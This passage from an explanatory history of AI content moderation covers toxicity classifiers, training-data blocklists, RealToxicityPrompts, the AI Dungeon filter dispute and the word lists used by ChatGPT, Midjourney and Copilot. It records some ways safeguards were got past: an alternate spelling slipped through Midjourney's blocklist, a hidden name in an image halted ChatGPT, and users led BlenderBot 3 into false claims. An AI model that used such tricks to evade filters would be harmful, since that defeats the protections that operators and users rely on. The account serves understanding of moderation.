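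The last row of the table shows an attempt to do without a separate filter. Xu and colleagues ran a safety classifier over BlenderBot's training conversations. Wherever it flagged the last message or the reply, they replaced the reply with a change of subject, then trained the model on the edited data. They wanted to avoid a separate filter because running a second model takes extra computing power, and anyone who downloads an open chatbot can remove the filter. They edited the offensive conversations rather than deleting them because a model that had never seen an insult might copy one back to the user.

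The edited data made the model safer, but less so than the filter did. The best version gave acceptable replies 78.3% of the time, compared with 94.4% for the best single filter. Another version, trained on the edited conversations from the start, changed the subject in 97.2% of its replies to Reddit conversations and only 0.4% of its replies to small talk, but under attack, 68.3% of its replies were acceptable. It may have learned to recognise Reddit's style better than offensive language.

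Even the safest systems had obvious gaps. The bot whose classifier was trained on attacks was asked whether it would kill someone if nobody could see, and it said this was a tough question and it didn't know if it could do it. When asked for its least favourite country, it said it lived in the United States and hated it there. The judges were all English speakers in the United States, and the researchers admit that relying on agreement among several of them could miss content that offends minorities.

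### LaMDA and BlenderBot 3

Google's LaMDA, a much larger chatbot that the company described in January 2022, made the safety check part of choosing a reply. The model drafted several answers to each message, then scored each draft for safety and quality, which Google had trained it to do using crowd workers' ratings. The system discarded drafts below a safety threshold and sent the best of the rest. This takes more computing than writing a single draft, but if one draft is unsafe, the user can still get a real answer instead of a change of subject. Besides offensive language, the raters' rules covered harms such as misinformation and advice that could lead to serious injury.

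In August 2022, Meta (formerly Facebook) opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public. It kept the older safety design, in which a classifier and a word list checked for problems and the chatbot changed the subject when they found one. Users could also report bad replies, which Meta wanted to use for training. Within days, journalists and other users had got it to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and to claim that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election. A classifier trained to find offensive language was unlikely to stop the election claim, because it contains no insult, slur or threat.

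## Toxicity scores used to clean training text and grade language models

Safety layers work on finished chatbots, but between 2019 and 2021 researchers also began using comment-moderation tools while building language models. They used the tools first to choose a model's training text and then to measure how offensive its output was. Lucy Vasserman of Jigsaw told Tech Brew (2023) that her team had built Perspective for conversations between people, and that its use on generative models came later.

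### The word list behind C4

A language model learns to write by predicting the next token in huge amounts of text, most of it copied from the web. In 2019 Google researchers built one such collection, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4), from a public copy of the web. They deleted what looked like junk, such as placeholder text, and every page that contained any word on a public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", according to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019).

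The list came from the stock-photo company Shutterstock, which used it to keep certain words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock's *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* describes the choice of words as subjective and gives the company's test: "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" Wrongly listing a word does little harm in search suggestions, because people can still type it, but C4 removed every page that contained a listed word.

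Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version made without its blocklist. The blocklist removed 8% of the documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens. Removed documents were on average more than three times as long as those that stayed, probably because a long page has more chances to contain a listed word.

The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual. Others dealt with medicine, science, law or politics. Among identity terms, those for sexual orientation were the most likely to occur in removed pages. In a small sample that the researchers read, 36% of the removed documents mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were not offensive or sexual. Some discussed same-sex marriage. Although most of these pages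 were offensive or sexual, the list also removed many harmless uses of the words that a model needs in its training text.

Dodge and colleagues compared dialects using the same statistical model of tweets as Sap and colleagues. The list removed 42% of documents in African American English (AAE) and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% in white-aligned English. As in the tweet studies, part of this gap may come from the dialect model, because the list contains a reclaimed slur common in AAE.

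The list also can't be the main reason that C4 contains so little AAE. Only 0.07% of C4's documents are in that dialect. If the list removed 42% of the AAE documents originally present, their share without it would still have been only about 0.11%.

### RealToxicityPrompts

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, created what became the usual test of whether a model writes offensive text. It works in four steps:

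1. The researchers scored sentences from web pages with Perspective and picked 25,000 from each quarter of the score range.
2. They cut each sentence in half and kept the first half as a prompt. About 22,000 of the 100,000 prompts scored above 0.5 and counted as toxic.
3. They had each model continue each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens.
4. They scored the continuations with Perspective.

The test has two measures. Expected maximum toxicity is the highest score among a prompt's 25 continuations, averaged over all prompts. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more. For GPT-3, the toxicity probability was 87% after toxic prompts and 50% after non-toxic ones. For the other four models, it was between 44% and 60% after non-toxic prompts.

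These figures sound worse than they are, because a prompt counts against the model if even one of its 25 continuations is toxic. If the risk were the same for every prompt, GPT-3 would reach 50% by writing something toxic only 2.7% of the time. The design also magnifies Perspective's mistakes. If Perspective wrongly flagged 1% of harmless continuations, a model that never wrote anything toxic would still get a toxicity probability of 22%.

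The researchers checked Perspective against their own judgement on 100 web documents and 100 continuations by GPT-2. They agreed with it on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the continuations. But human judges could not have replaced Perspective, because the full test produces 2.5 million continuations per model, and one person spending ten seconds on each would need almost 7,000 hours to rate them.

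Gehman and colleagues also tried to make GPT-2 less toxic. Blocking every word on the Shutterstock list lowered GPT-2's toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts only from 48% to 43%. Further training on web documents that Perspective had scored as non-toxic lowered it to 23%. PPLM, a method that uses a toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generates text, lowered it to 17% but took 14 seconds per continuation instead of 0.2.

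Other developers soon adopted the test. Google used it for a large model described in *GLaM* (2021), and Stanford included it in HELM, a public comparison of language models.

### Lower scores and what people thought of them

In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, studied how far filtering could lower these figures. They made three versions of C4 by removing documents with Perspective scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, and trained a model of the same size on each. The last two columns of the table give the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts a text.

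| Highest score allowed | Documents kept | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Loss on text scoring below 0.1 | Loss on text scoring 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 100% | 44% | 87% | 2.30 | 2.62 |
| 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% | 2.32 | 3.28 |
| 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% | 2.47 | 3.52 |

Filtering the model's output worked better than any of these. The model generated up to four continuations, stopping at the first that a BERT classifier scored below 0.01 for toxicity. With the training data unchanged, this reduced the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts from 44% to 5%. Adding the strictest training-data filter reduced it to 1%.

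The researchers then had people rate 300 continuations from each system, deliberately including many with high scores. On average, people also found the filtered systems less toxic, so the improvement was real. But high scores became less reliable. After the strongest measures, people disagreed with Perspective about most of the continuations it scored above 0.75. With the strictest training filter, 30.2% of the continuations that scored above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

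When harmful text becomes rare, a larger share of what any classifier flags is harmless, even if its error rates stay the same. A developer who keeps trying to lower a model's toxicity score at that point might mainly be training it to avoid harmless words such as "gay".

The test's 20-token limit also caused errors. It could cut a longer word down to "ass", which Perspective then scored as an obscenity, much like the Scunthorpe problem.

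Filtering the training text also made the model worse at predicting text about some groups. Its loss rose more on Wikipedia sentences about actresses than on sentences about actors, and more on text about ethnic minorities than on text about European Americans. The largest increase was for Hispanic Americans, although the unfiltered model had predicted text about them best. Loss also rose more on tweets in African American English (AAE) than on tweets in white-aligned English.

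The output filter barely changed the loss for any group, but Welbl and colleagues warn against relying on that result. A filter that accepts at least a share ε of texts can raise the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. For a 100-token text and a 10% acceptance rate, the limit is 0.023. Even a filter that rejected every mention of actresses could therefore have almost no effect on the loss.

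When the researchers used tweets as prompts, Perspective's scores suggested that the filtered model still wrote more toxic text after AAE tweets. The toxicity probability was 22%, compared with 14% after white-aligned tweets. Human raters judged 100 continuations for each dialect and found no clear difference.

### What detoxification cost in African American English

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) compared dialects more directly. It used tweets in AAE and versions of them in white-aligned English with the same meaning, so a difference in subject could not explain the results. (The lead researcher, Albert Xu, is not the Xu of the BlenderBot study.)

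"Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices" (2021) tested four methods for making GPT-2's output less toxic: further training on non-toxic comments, PPLM, picking the least toxic of ten outputs, and GeDi, which combines the model's word probabilities with those of a second, smaller model. All four depended on labelled comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments set.

The main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 50 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 50 tokens. The original GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African American English (AAE) as on white-aligned English. With GeDi at its strongest plotted setting, the ratio was almost 400.

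That number is easy to misuse because it applies to one method at an extreme setting, and perplexity can become enormous when a model gives almost no probability to a few of the words. For their main comparison, the researchers used a much weaker setting of GeDi. With PPLM, perplexity rose less, by a factor of 2.1 on harmless white-aligned tweets and 4.3 on harmless tweets containing identity terms.

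Crowd-workers also compared continuations from the original and modified models, using 50 prompts in each dialect. The modified models produced less toxic text, but they strayed from the subject more often when the prompt was in AAE. For example, workers preferred GeDi's continuation for staying on topic half as often after AAE prompts as after white-aligned ones. The sample was small, but the comparisons support the perplexity results. An AAE speaker using such a model might have to switch dialects to get a sensible answer.

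### One tool as label, filter and judge

Hartmann and colleagues argue that the field's methods were circular, because researchers used Perspective to label datasets, filter training text and then grade the resulting models. If Perspective gives a harmless post in African American English (AAE) a high toxicity score, the filter removes the post, the model learns to write less AAE, and Perspective then gives the model a better grade. If it instead misses a veiled insult, the insult stays in the training text, and Perspective will probably miss it again when the model repeats it.

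Welbl and colleagues avoided part of this problem by using a separate classifier for their output filter. But that classifier was also trained on Civil Comments, and they chose Perspective for the training filter because it best matched the test. Even Xu and colleagues used Perspective to decide which tweets were harmless, so that comparison left out harmless tweets that Perspective misjudged. Both studies found the problem partly by asking people rather than relying only on Perspective scores.

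The scores also changed over time. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* reports that rescoring the RealToxicityPrompts prompts in February 2023 reduced the number rated toxic from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper gives the net decrease as 49%, though these counts work out to 46%. Only 232 prompts moved from non-toxic to toxic.

Many of the changes were probably corrections. In 2020 Perspective gave a score of 0.87 to a statement that Semen Padang was an Indonesian football club, and 0.84 to the beginning of a sentence about arthropods. By 2023 these scores had fallen to 0.01 and 0.11. They are among the ten largest drops, so they aren't typical, but they show how strange some of the original "toxic" labels were. The new version also gave some odd scores, such as 0.60 for a remark about "assloads of animated shorts", which had previously scored 0.14.

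Corrections still made comparisons unfair if researchers had scored different models at different times. When the same team rescored the 37 models in HELM, the share of toxic continuations changed for 13 of them, which led to 24 changes in rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th to 23rd because its share fell from 10.7% to 9.0%. A jump of 12 places from such a small change suggests that many of the models were nearly tied. The least toxic models, many of them made by the researchers' employer, Cohere, hardly moved in the ranking.

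Papers on detoxification had the same problem. One method, UDDIA, had a published expected maximum toxicity of 33.2%, which fell to 23.6% when it was rescored only months later. It had been compared with older methods whose scores were copied from a 2021 study. Because newer versions of Perspective tended to give lower scores, a new method could look better than an old one just because it was scored later. Researchers can avoid this by rescoring all the text at once, but only until Perspective closes at the end of December.

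### The case for filtering, and the judges of 2026

Developers still had reason to filter training text. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on either toxic or non-toxic documents. Its toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts was 77% with the toxic documents and 23% with the non-toxic ones. In *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), OpenAI admitted that it had filtered GPT-3's training text less aggressively than it might have because it had regarded the model as an internal research project. For later models, it filtered the text with its own classifiers and measured the effect with its own metrics. It also acknowledged that such filtering can introduce harmful biases.

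Human ratings were also an imperfect standard. The raters in the DeepMind study agreed with one another only about as well as the crowd-workers who labelled Wikipedia comments for *Ex Machina*.

The DeepMind results are good evidence for mild filtering. Removing the highest-scoring 15% of documents reduced the toxicity probability after non-toxic prompts by 16 percentage points and hardly affected the loss on low-scoring text. The strictest filter removed another 63% of the corpus but lowered the toxicity probability by only 11 more points.

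No single tool has replaced Perspective for scoring the toxicity of model output, and some researchers kept using it almost until the service ended. *SGM* (2025) used it to grade models that handle both images and text. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used it to grade seven language models, partly because researchers already considered it credible.

The main alternatives to Perspective are Detoxify, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, guard models such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, and general language models prompted to act as judges. Hartmann and colleagues find problems with all of them. Detoxify covers only seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the writer's intent. OpenAI's endpoint is free, but OpenAI can change the model behind it without changing the name users call, so scores could drift as Perspective's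 did. With a guard model or a general language model, researchers can write the definition of harm into the prompt, but two studies that use different prompts may then be measuring different things. Hartmann and colleagues recommend human labels where possible, and otherwise downloadable classifiers with fixed version numbers. They also want researchers who use a language model as a judge to publish its settings and prompt.

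## OpenAI's first content filter and the AI Dungeon dispute of 2021

In 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, one of the models graded with RealToxicityPrompts. It did so through an API, which lets a developer's program send text to the model and get a continuation back. Wired's *It Began as an AI-Fueled Dungeon Game. It Got Much Darker* (2021) reports that OpenAI required most customers to use filters it had built against profanity, hate speech and sexual content. OpenAI exempted Latitude, the small company that made AI Dungeon. In 2021 the two companies and the game's players argued over what a filter should block and who should read the text it flagged.

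### A model that answered 0, 1 or 2

The filter was a language model. A developer's program sent it a text followed by the word "Label:", and the model returned a single token, 0 for safe, 1 for sensitive or 2 for unsafe. The prompt contained no definitions or examples, so the model must have learned what the numbers meant in training, and developers had no written policy to edit. *Content-Filter JS code*, a developer's translation of OpenAI's sample program, sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model pick its most likely token, and requests the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens.

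The program needed those probabilities because OpenAI expected some of the 2s to be false positives. The API returned each probability as a natural logarithm, so 0 meant certainty and lower numbers meant less confidence. OpenAI set the threshold for a 2 at −0.355, which is a probability of about 0.70. A copy of the code posted by robgon-art (2021), in *Get warning level of text from GPT-3*, works like this:

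1. If the model answers 0 or 1, keep that answer.
2. If it answers 2 with a log-probability of −0.355 or higher, keep the 2.
3. If it answers 2 with a lower log-probability, use whichever of 0 and 1 is likelier. If neither is among the ten tokens, keep the 2.
4. If it answers anything else, treat the text as a 2.

Osho posted a borderline case on OpenAI's developer forum under the title *Content filter and logprobs labelling a bunch of animal names*. GPT-3 had written a list of animals, from bee and mouse to possum and coyote, followed by a remark about Japanese. The filter labelled the text 2, or unsafe, with a log-probability of −0.35437253, which is a probability of 70.16%. The threshold in OpenAI's code is 70.12%, so the list counts as unsafe by 0.04 percentage points.

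OpenAI's staff told Osho that the list was "good to go" because its score was above the threshold. Another user pointed out that this was the wrong way round. A developer who followed the advice would have shown users the texts that the model flagged as unsafe with the most confidence and held back those it flagged with less.

The rule could also produce odd results when the model's confidence was low. Suppose the model gave a text a 42% chance of being unsafe, 30% of being safe and 28% of being sensitive. It would output 2 (unsafe), but the program would discard that label for low confidence and assign 0 (safe), even though the model had given the text only a 30% chance of being safe.

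When Giada asked about the filter's design in *How does the content filter work?*, OpenAI staff nonetheless replied that it was built to err on the side of caution. That caution must have come mostly from the model's training, since the threshold rule could only lower a rating of 2, except when the model gave an answer other than the three numbers. OpenAI still accepts this trade-off, explaining on its help page *Why are Playground outputs misclassified as unsafe?* that the current system may flag safe text because missing harmful text would be worse.

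The filter was weaker outside English. In *Other languages and unsafe completions*, Cosmin reported that it had flagged harmless Romanian text, and asked what to do about "cum", which is Romanian for "how". The staff answered that the API worked best in English and quoted OpenAI's general advice not to show users any text labelled 2. A Romanian product that followed this advice would have had to withhold ordinary sentences.

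A label of 2 also didn't show what was wrong with a text, and swearing alone could be enough to trigger it. In *Moderation Endpoint vs Content Filter alpha*, a developer complained that the endpoint OpenAI introduced in 2022 passed obscene text that the old filter had labelled unsafe. A single scale was of little use to a company that wanted to permit swearing but forbid something much worse.

### AI Dungeon gets GPT-3

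Latitude was one such company. In its text adventure game, AI Dungeon, the player types an action and a language model writes what happens next. Latitude launched the game in December 2019 using an earlier model that OpenAI had released openly, and the game had 100,000 players within the month. According to Wired, players soon discovered that the game was good at writing sexual scenes. It also started such scenes unprompted, for example when a player mounted a dragon to travel, and it sometimes included children in them.

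Latitude first tried filtering words, with an optional "safe mode" that removed the model's suggestions if they contained certain terms. Some players thought this improved the erotic writing, because the model used more euphemisms. For a while in 2020 the game also replaced "rape" with "respect", but Latitude dropped that experiment.

AI Dungeon began using GPT-3 in July 2020. According to the game's announcement, this followed several weeks of work with OpenAI, including fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of text. Latitude offered the resulting model, called Dragon, to paying players, and OpenAI promoted the game as an example of what its technology could do. As late as February 2021, Latitude's chief executive, Nick Walton, told Utah Business that the company was less interested in restricting content than in helping players avoid what they didn't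 want to see.

### The demand and the rushed filter

OpenAI said that in April 2021 a new monitoring system showed some players typing words that led the game to write sexual scenes involving children. The company asked Latitude to act immediately. "This is not the future for AI that any of us want," said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

Latitude describes the beginning differently. In *OpenAI and Filters*, a later apology to AI Dungeon players, the company says that it noticed players publishing such stories in early 2021 and raised the matter with OpenAI itself. OpenAI then prohibited this content, with Latitude's support, and let the company choose between building its own filter in a very short time and adopting OpenAI's, which would also have blocked sex in general and the violence common in fantasy games. Latitude built its own, believing that OpenAI might otherwise cut off its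 access.

On 26 April Latitude switched the filter on as a test without telling anyone. Players began to see the message "The AI doesn't know what to say" and traded theories about the cause. Latitude explained in a blog post the next day that the filter was meant to stop sexual content involving minors. The company promised to keep allowing consensual adult content, violence and profanity.

The filter blocked much more than that. The best-known false flag was for an "8-year-old laptop". Vice's *Text Adventure Game Community In Chaos Over Moderators Reading Their Erotica* describes how the filter flagged a player's story about a ballerina with a twisted ankle just after the player swore. In the same player's story about a mother, the filter stopped the game from mentioning her children, even when she hugged them goodbye before work. Walton said these flags were errors.

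Latitude has not explained how the filter worked, beyond calling it simple and poorly executed. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* calls it a blocklist. It may have looked for a word suggesting a child near a word suggesting sex, though this is a guess from the examples. The laptop sentence, which TechSpot (2021) gives as "I turn on my 8-year-old laptop", fits this rule because it contains an age and a phrase with a sexual meaning. TechSpot's other example, a line about a "stupid green-jacket-wearing British boy", fits only if something earlier in the story supplied the sexual word.

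Players also posted scenes that the filter should have caught but didn't. We can't tell from screenshots how common either kind of error was, because people post the most absurd cases, and Latitude never published error rates. But Latitude conceded in its apology that false positives made it hard to write stories, even for players who understood the rules.

### Who read the stories

Stories in AI Dungeon were private unless a player chose to share them. Latitude said in its blog post that its staff would review flagged content to improve the filter, enforce the rules and comply with the law. Latitude later added that a reviewer would stop reading if the flag looked wrong, but might look through the player's other stories if the flag looked correct. Walton told Vice that this happened in "very few cases".

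Many players found this worse than the false flags. One told Wired that the community felt betrayed. She and others accepted that Latitude should police public stories, but not private fiction about adults. Another player, who had been using the game to deal with their experience of child sexual abuse, told Vice that the changes didn't seem meant to protect people like them. Others worried more about future rules than this one. One wrote in the game's chat that almost everyone might accept a ban on underage content, but that the rules would keep expanding.

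Evidence that private stories had not been secure emerged in the same week as the new policy. A researcher using the name AetherDevSecOps had found a flaw that let anyone download unpublished stories in bulk, and reported it to Latitude on 19 April. He had found the same flaw once before, so after Latitude fixed it he published the details in *AI Dungeon Public Disclosure Vulnerability Report* (2021). Latitude did not notify players until nearly six months after the breach, according to Kotaku Australia (2021).

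The flaw was unrelated to the filter, but the report showed how much sexual content a human reviewer might see. In a sample of 188,000 adventures, 31.4% contained words that the researcher considered purely sexual. Adding words with both sexual and innocent meanings raised the share to 46.3%. He called these figures minimums because his list was incomplete, though the second could also be too high because some of the ambiguous words would have been used innocently.

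In a separate leak in May, someone posted about 100 extracts from players' stories on the message board 4chan. AI Dungeon's *Taskup Data Incident* traces them to a contractor who was labelling text to help OpenAI build better filters for sexual content involving children. Latitude says that OpenAI had passed on the stories without Latitude's knowledge or permission, and that Latitude was slow to tell players partly because OpenAI had to approve its public statements. This is Latitude's version, written after it had moved to other suppliers.

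Players then found that some of the unwanted content came from the text Latitude had used to fine-tune its model. Latitude admits it should have screened out the unsafe content. It removed this text and trained a new model, but says it later discovered that OpenAI had also trained its underlying model on unsafe data. The game therefore continued to write forbidden scenes by itself. The first filter could ban people automatically, so some players lost their accounts over text they hadn't written.

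### What changed in August

Latitude ended manual review in August 2021. By then it was also using OpenAI's filter, as OpenAI now required. In the middle of that month, the two companies agreed that the game would send input that triggered OpenAI's filter to one of Latitude's own models instead of blocking it, much as some chatbots now send flagged requests to a weaker model. Techdirt notes that the replies were slower. OpenAI no longer had to supply text it objected to. The change did not reduce false positives, but it let players continue their stories when their input was wrongly flagged.

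A more accurate filter in April would have solved only some of Latitude's problems. It would have let the laptop and the goodbye hug through, and staff would have had less reason to open harmless stories. But staff would still have read the correctly flagged stories, and then perhaps the rest of those players' writing, under a policy that players heard about only after the filter was running. Players would still have had no warning of the test and no proper way to appeal, since Walton said in the first week that Latitude was still working on a way to report false positives. Even a perfect filter would have flagged scenes that the model wrote unprompted, so Latitude also needed a record of who had written what in order to ban the right people.

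Better privacy would not have fixed the matching either, and it could have made mistakes harder to correct. Having a person read the story is the obvious way to catch a wrongful ban, and developers need real examples to train a better classifier. Latitude's later design mostly avoids this conflict by not punishing private writing. AI Dungeon's current guide says the company never moderates unpublished stories. The game generates several replies to each input and uses one that passes the filter, an approach similar to LaMDA's. If none passes, the game shows the player a message explaining what happened and how to continue.

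By the time of the August agreement, Latitude had lost many of its players' goodwill. The game's rating on Google's app store fell from a high of 4.8 to 2.6 within weeks. A rival called NovelAI attracted more than 6,000 people to its chat server within days, before it had released a test version. Some of the people who left AI Dungeon were moving to NovelAI, which was built on an open model, so OpenAI could not block the forbidden scenes there.

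In November 2021 OpenAI (2021) opened its API to all developers in supported countries and banned all adult content, because its system could not reliably tell harmful uses from acceptable ones. It said it hoped to allow some of this content again as its filters improved, and was testing filters for specific categories with some customers.

### Word lists in other products

Other companies used blocklists, as forum scripts had in the 1990s, to filter far more capable language models. GitHub's Copilot, an assistant that completes computer code, had a list of 1,170 words that it would neither respond to nor write. GitHub stored the list as hashes, codes computed from the words, so that nobody could simply read it, but Brendan Dolan-Gavitt of New York University worked out what it contained. According to NYU's *Banned*, it included offensive terms but also "Israel", "Palestine", "liberal" and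 "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt thought some entries were there to spare the company embarrassment.

Programmers ran into problems when their code contained ordinary words. In a GitHub discussion titled *Copilot stops working on gender related subjects*, developers complained that the assistant stopped making suggestions when a file contained "gender" or "sex". One worked in fashion, where customer databases routinely include age and gender. The word "gender" gives almost no indication of whether code is offensive, and a program that handles customer records may use it in many files.

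A single bad result was a bigger risk for image generators, because a picture can be pornographic or gory even when the prompt is polite. In February 2023 Midjourney was blocking "placenta", "fallopian tubes", "cervix" and other words for the reproductive system, and sometimes briefly locked out people who used them. PetaPixel's *Midjourney Bans Words About the Reproductive System to Fight AI Porn* (2023) reports that the ban was meant to be temporary. Two months later, The Intercept's *AI Art Sites Censor Prompts About Abortion* (2023) found that "abortion", "condom" and "speculum" were banned too, although "stethoscope", "liver" and "kidney" were not. Midjourney was blocking terms from women's medicine as pornographic, much as the word list used to filter C4 had removed medical pages along with sexual ones.

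Midjourney's banned-word filter was also easy to get around. It refused "gynecological exam" but accepted the British spelling, "gynaecological", and the model produced images of naked and mutilated women, which neither person who tried the prompt had asked for. The model had learned to associate the subject with such images, and blocking one spelling didn't change that. Bill Howe, a researcher at the University of Washington, told The Intercept that companies could correct the training images instead, but that this was slow and expensive, so they chose the cheapest and quickest option, which was to "lock down the prompts". Midjourney's founder, David Holz, said he was testing a replacement that wouldn't rely on banned words.

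Microsoft used the same quick fix a year later. In March 2024 one of its engineers complained to the US Federal Trade Commission about disturbing pictures from the company's image generator. Within days the generator was blocking the prompts "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty", a slang term for cannabis. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Scrambles To Block Copilot From Creating Nightmarish Images* (2024) reports that it also blocked the misspelling "pro choce". But The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024) reports that other problems remained, such as images of violent car crashes. The company had blocked the phrases in the complaint, which covered only what the engineer had happened to try.

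### The names ChatGPT would not write

In late November 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-response whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". They soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza. Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024) attributes this to a hard-coded filter on the model's output. The names worked normally in OpenAI's API, so the block was part of the ChatGPT product, not something the model had learned.

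The likely origin is a legal threat. ChatGPT had falsely stated that Hood, an Australian mayor, went to prison for bribery, when he had exposed the wrongdoing. He threatened to sue for defamation and gave OpenAI 28 days to act. In April 2023, OpenAI agreed to filter out the false statements. Ars Technica first saw ChatGPT stop at his name a few months later. Turley, a law professor, had complained publicly about an invented sexual harassment accusation. Scorza, an Italian data protection expert, had written about how to make OpenAI delete his data, according to Techdirt's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*.

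The explanation is weaker for the others. Zittrain, a Harvard professor, said he had never asked OpenAI to exclude him, and nobody found a reason for blocking Faber, a television journalist. OpenAI said one of its tools had flagged "David Mayer" by mistake, and it removed the block. It would not discuss the remaining names, though a spokesman told The New York Times that ChatGPT sometimes withholds information about people to protect their privacy (*Why Wouldn't ChatGPT Say This Dead Professor's Name?*, 2024).

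A name filter blocks everyone who has the name, so a teacher with a pupil called David Mayer could not have used ChatGPT to sort a class list. It also gives strangers a way to interrupt the chatbot. Riley Goodside, who works on prompts at Scale AI, hid "David Mayer" in faint letters in a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the picture. Ars Technica pointed out that a website could keep ChatGPT from reading its pages by adding one of the names. Turley saw the filter as a further harm, because the program had first made false claims about him and then "effectively erased" him.

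### Why companies keep lists

Still, a blocklist suited OpenAI's problem with Hood. Retraining a model takes time, and nobody could have promised that the new version would never repeat the false claim in different words. A program that stops at an exact name is quick to write and works every time the name appears, which a lawyer can check. Techdirt argues that such blocks may be the cheapest way for a company to avoid nuisance lawsuits, but that a company can't block the name of everyone who might complain. That seems right, since blocking six names is a minor inconvenience to most users, but blocking sixty thousand would make the chatbot useless for reading the news.

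Speed matters for publicity as well as for lawsuits. Dolan-Gavitt suspected that companies used lists partly for better motives and partly to avoid being the subject of the next viral thread about AI gone wrong. When a bad picture is circulating, a company can block the prompt that produced it the same day and look for the underlying fault later or not at all.

Business customers may also want to exclude words of their own. Microsoft's *Content filter annotations* lists a profanity blocklist and a custom blocklist alongside the trained classifiers in its Azure OpenAI service. AI Dungeon used to let players ban words from their own stories. Its *What happened to Banned Words?* says it dropped the feature partly because newer models don't let it adjust the probability of individual words. Players now write instructions to the model instead.

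## Moderation endpoints offered with language models, from 2022

In August 2022, OpenAI introduced a moderation endpoint to replace the GPT-3 content filter. A moderation endpoint is a web service that takes a text and returns scores or flags for a fixed set of harm categories. With separate scores instead of the old filter's single scale, a company like Latitude could allow erotic stories about adults and still block those involving children.

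OpenAI had built its own classifiers because existing test sets often did not reflect the misuse it was seeing. In March 2022 it said that some sets lumped everything together as "toxicity" and that others used prompts unlike those of real users. Its examples of misuse that its early risk assessments had not emphasised were spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies, and the endpoint's categories covered only the role-play.

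### Five categories with severity levels

Markov and colleagues, who built the endpoint's classifier at OpenAI, sorted harmful text into five categories and gave three of them severity levels.

| Category | Harmful, worst level first | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | Content involving minors; acts that would be illegal in real life; other erotic content | Medical and sex education material |
| Hate | Threats or calls for violence against a group; derogatory stereotypes or support for hateful statements | Neutral mentions of a group; hate quoted in order to comment on it |
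| Violence | Extremely graphic violence; threats or support for violence | Neutral depictions in context |
| Self-harm | Graphic descriptions or support (no levels) | |
| Harassment | Text that may torment or annoy real people, or make harassment likelier (no levels) | |

The levels separate a call to kill everyone in a group from a claim that the group is dishonest. They also reduced disagreement among the labellers. The rules still ignore some kinds of context. For example, they count "I will kill you" as violence, although the researchers accept that it may be harmless in fiction. The researchers also say the categories best fit American data, and they mostly used American law to decide which sexual acts were illegal.

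The classifier started as a small GPT model trained to predict text. The researchers removed its last layer, which picks the next token, and attached eight small networks called heads. Five heads score the five categories, and the other three score only the worst level of sexual content, hate and violence. Each head has its own hidden layer of 256 units, so training on one category interferes less with the others than in a single network with eight outputs.

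### Finding rare examples

Hateful threats were even rarer in OpenAI's traffic than self-harm, at 0.017% of prompts against 0.04%. At that rate, a labeller would have to read about 5,900 random prompts to find one threat. The researchers therefore used active learning, in which the model's own scores help decide which texts people label next:

1. They took a large random sample of OpenAI's traffic, masked personal information and scored every text with the current model.
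2. They picked some texts at random, some that scored above a threshold in a category, and some that scored close to 0.5, where the model was least certain.
3. They combined the three groups and adjusted the mix so that the commonest kinds of traffic did not dominate. A source with 100 times as many texts as another got only 10 times the weight.
4. People labelled the chosen texts, and the researchers retrained the model and started again.

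The researchers tested active learning against random sampling. Both runs began with 6,000 labelled public texts. In each of three rounds, they trained a model, scored 500,000 texts from OpenAI's traffic and added about 2,000 of them to the training data after labelling. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were harmful in at least one category, compared with 3.4% of those chosen at random.

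The gain from active learning over random sampling ranged from 10 times as many examples of sexual content involving minors to 22 times as many hateful threats. The share of texts about self-harm rose from 0.09% to 1.85%. At those rates, collecting 100 examples of self-harm would take about 5,400 labels instead of 111,000. The factor of 22 is imprecise. If the percentages describe the roughly 6,000 texts added in each run, random sampling found only about two hateful threats and active learning about 40.

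Active learning works best on harm that the current model already partly detects. If the model confidently scores a harmful text as safe, perhaps because the text uses a new code word, that text can enter the training data only through the random sample, where such cases are extremely rare. OpenAI's staff also tried to fool each new version before release, which can find some of these cases, but the researchers admit they could not do this on a large scale.

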